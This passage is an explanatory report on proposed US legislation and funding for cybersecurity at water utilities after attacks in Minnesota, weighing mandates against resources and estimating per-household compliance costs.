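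On 10 August, two weeks after the attacks on Minnesota's water systems, Democratic senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Water Cyber Shield Act. Willson (2026), in *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations*, reports that the bill would let the EPA require utilities to fix weaknesses the agency finds, and would make security evaluations compulsory for large utilities. According to Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, it would also set different standards for different tiers of utility and provide $600 million a year. The bill had not become law when they wrote in October.

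Supporters of mandates argue that voluntary advice has had long enough to work. Michael Garcia, a former CISA official who now works for a lobbying firm, told Willson that utilities had lacked basic protections that experts had known about for decades. The National Association of Water Companies, which represents private utilities, also called for stronger standards after the attacks, as Westerling reports in *Minnesota Water System Attacks Prompt NAWC Call For Stronger Cybersecurity Standards*. Its members may find it easier than a small town to afford compliance, since private utilities can often recover approved costs through their rates.

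Opponents say a town still needs staff to carry out an order. Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican who chairs the Senate's environment committee, called the attacks "frightening" but argued for more resources. She told Willson that utilities "don't know what to ask for" because they have never had to deal with such attacks. Lawmakers from both parties have long been reluctant to put new requirements on the smallest systems.

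Tatyana Bolton, who heads an industry coalition for OT security, called for a Binding Operational Directive that requires basic controls, according to ASIS International. CISA's Binding Operational Directives apply only to federal agencies, so Congress would have to pass a new law to impose the same controls on a town's waterworks.

The cost of compliance per household depends heavily on the utility's size. Suppose a security specialist costs $120,000 a year. A utility with 1,300 household connections would pay about $90 per household, while one with 200 connections would pay $600. If 20 small utilities shared the specialist equally, each would pay $6,000. If Congress divided the bill's $600 million equally among the country's 150,000 drinking-water and wastewater providers, each would get only $4,000 a year.

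That is still far more than some existing programmes offer. The EPA has announced $11.75 million for ten projects at midsize and large drinking-water systems, which also has to cover extreme weather. Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, wants at least $3 billion over several years for state and local cybersecurity. She would spend part of it on replacing old controls, and on manual controls and physical safety devices that work when the computers fail.

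Some of the most useful measures are cheap. Changing a default password costs almost nothing, and a float switch costs far less than a specialist's salary, although an electrician must install it and someone must keep testing it. A law could reasonably require such measures of every utility. Testing a learned model against poisoning and false data takes skills that a two-person public works department won't have, so that duty would better suit vendors and large utilities. Vendors would also have to disclose the AI in their products, as the December 2025 joint principles recommend.
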